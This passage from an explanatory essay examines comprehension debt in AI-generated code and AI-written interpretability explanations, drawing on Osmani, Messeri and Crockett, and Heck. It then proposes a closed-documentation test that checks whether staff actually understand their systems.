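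None of these cases involves a false AI-written explanation that nobody knew enough to challenge. Such errors would be hard to document because someone would first have to discover them.

### One person, a team and a field

#### Comprehension debt

Osmani defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Developers notice technical debt because it makes their work slow or awkward, but Osmani argues that comprehension debt creates false confidence because the code looks clean and passes its tests.

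Osmani argues that when people wrote all the code, a senior engineer could review it faster than a junior one could write it, and reviewing spread knowledge of the system through the team. AI now produces code faster than anyone can examine it, so Osmani concludes that companies can no longer assume their staff understand the code they have approved. This is an engineer's argument, not a measurement, although the experiments on individual programmers support parts of it.

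Oertel and colleagues measure cognitive debt, a related concept, as what one person doesn't understand about a particular program. Storey (2026) instead uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding, and suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release. Teams could also record why they made each change and meet regularly to rebuild their shared understanding of the system.

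A gap in one person's understanding may not be a gap in the team's. Suppose four engineers each answer four of eight questions about their system correctly. Together they can answer all eight if their knowledge differs enough, but only four if they all know the same answers. Their average score is 50% in both cases. A team that relies on members knowing different things also has to know whom to ask, and it loses some of its knowledge when someone leaves.

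#### Was anyone ever in full command?

A common reply is that no one has ever understood a large system completely. People have always relied on what Messeri and Crockett call communities of knowledge, in which each member benefits from the expertise of others. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study understood code they had written with AI better than code they had never seen. This supports a version of the reply, because in a large company the alternative to AI-assisted code is often a colleague's code.

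Most human-written model cards leave out evaluation and limitations, so an AI-written card with a few errors may leave readers better informed than one that omits those sections. Nobody designed the neurons and features inside a model, so AI-written explanations of them don't replace any earlier human knowledge. The danger there is that researchers will accept a tidy description and stop before they have found out what a feature does.

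Dividing knowledge among people works only if someone holds each part. An engineer who doesn't understand a colleague's code can ask the colleague, who can explain a decision and may admit to being unsure. If an AI agent wrote the code and nobody examined it, the engineer can only ask an AI.

*Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (Phoenix, 2026) accepts Osmani's description of the gap in human understanding, but considers the gap acceptable and rejects the remedy of trying to understand more. It argues that if a model can easily explain any part of a system on demand, people don't need to keep the explanation in their heads.

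This reply depends on the explanations being accurate. It is fairly convincing for ordinary code, because an engineer can check the explanation by reading and running the program. It is much less convincing for activations, since most of the specific claims in NLA texts did not match the input. Generating the explanation again would not help someone who can't tell which claims are false.

#### Messeri and Crockett on science

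Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, extend the worry to whole fields of research. They describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** Scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do, for example because a model predicts it accurately.
- **Exploratory breadth:** They believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
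- **Objectivity:** They believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it reflects its training data and developers.

The last two can arise even if every scientist understands their own project. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. In interpretability, researchers might concentrate on features that a short English phrase can describe and mistake them for everything the model computes. If most groups also used the same explainer and similar LLM judges, their studies could agree because they shared errors.

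Messeri and Crockett's case is strongest on individuals, where they can cite experiments. Their claims about whole fields are predictions, made in 2024 when many of the tools were new. They don't oppose all use of AI, and consider the risk low when scientists use it for work within their own expertise, such as code they could have written themselves with enough time. They also argue that more accurate AI would not remove the problem, because scientists might trust it even more.

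Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists in general suffer from such illusions. Every scientific explanation is incomplete, and researchers who treat explanations as provisional and try to refute them know this. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they collect the data. These methods also suit AI-written explanations, such as feature descriptions, but they help only if researchers use them to try to refute those explanations.

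### A test with the documentation closed

A team can look for hidden gaps by asking its staff to predict the effect of a change without consulting the documentation or an AI. Someone then makes the change and observes the result, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the documentation. These questions would suit the shop with the customer-service model:

- *Training moves from 16 processors to 32. How many updates will it take?* It will take 3,000 instead of 6,000, because each update now uses twice as many messages. Anyone who had learned about the pipeline from the false summary would expect no change, since the summary doesn't mention processors.
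- *An engineer edits the learning rate in the training loop's comment. What changes?* Nothing changes, because the launch script sets the learning rate.
- *An engineer suppresses the "refund" feature. Which messages will the model handle differently?* It will be those with order numbers, whether or not they ask for a refund.

Staff should also state how confident they are in each answer, so that the team can check their calibration the same way it would check an explainer's. Staff can then answer again with the documentation open, before anyone reveals the results.

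| Documentation closed | Documentation open | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The staff understand this part of the system |
| Wrong | Right | The documentation holds knowledge that the staff lack |
| Right | Wrong | The documentation misled people who knew better |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither the staff nor the documentation can be relied on here |

Nobody needs to memorise every setting, so it may be fine if staff can answer some questions correctly only with the documentation open. This becomes a problem if the same staff are responsible for checking that documentation. The team can plant a few false statements in a copy and count how many the staff find, as Oertel and colleagues did with code, to test whether they could check it.

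The team should record each person's answers separately, to distinguish knowledge that several people share from knowledge that only one person has. It also needs to supervise the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning.

A surprise test better measures what people normally understand, but announcing the test may improve their understanding. Oertel and colleagues concealed their test so that participants would not study the code unusually closely. They cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 people in each. People who relied on a device to store information remembered less in a surprise test, but the loss almost vanished when they knew that a test was coming.
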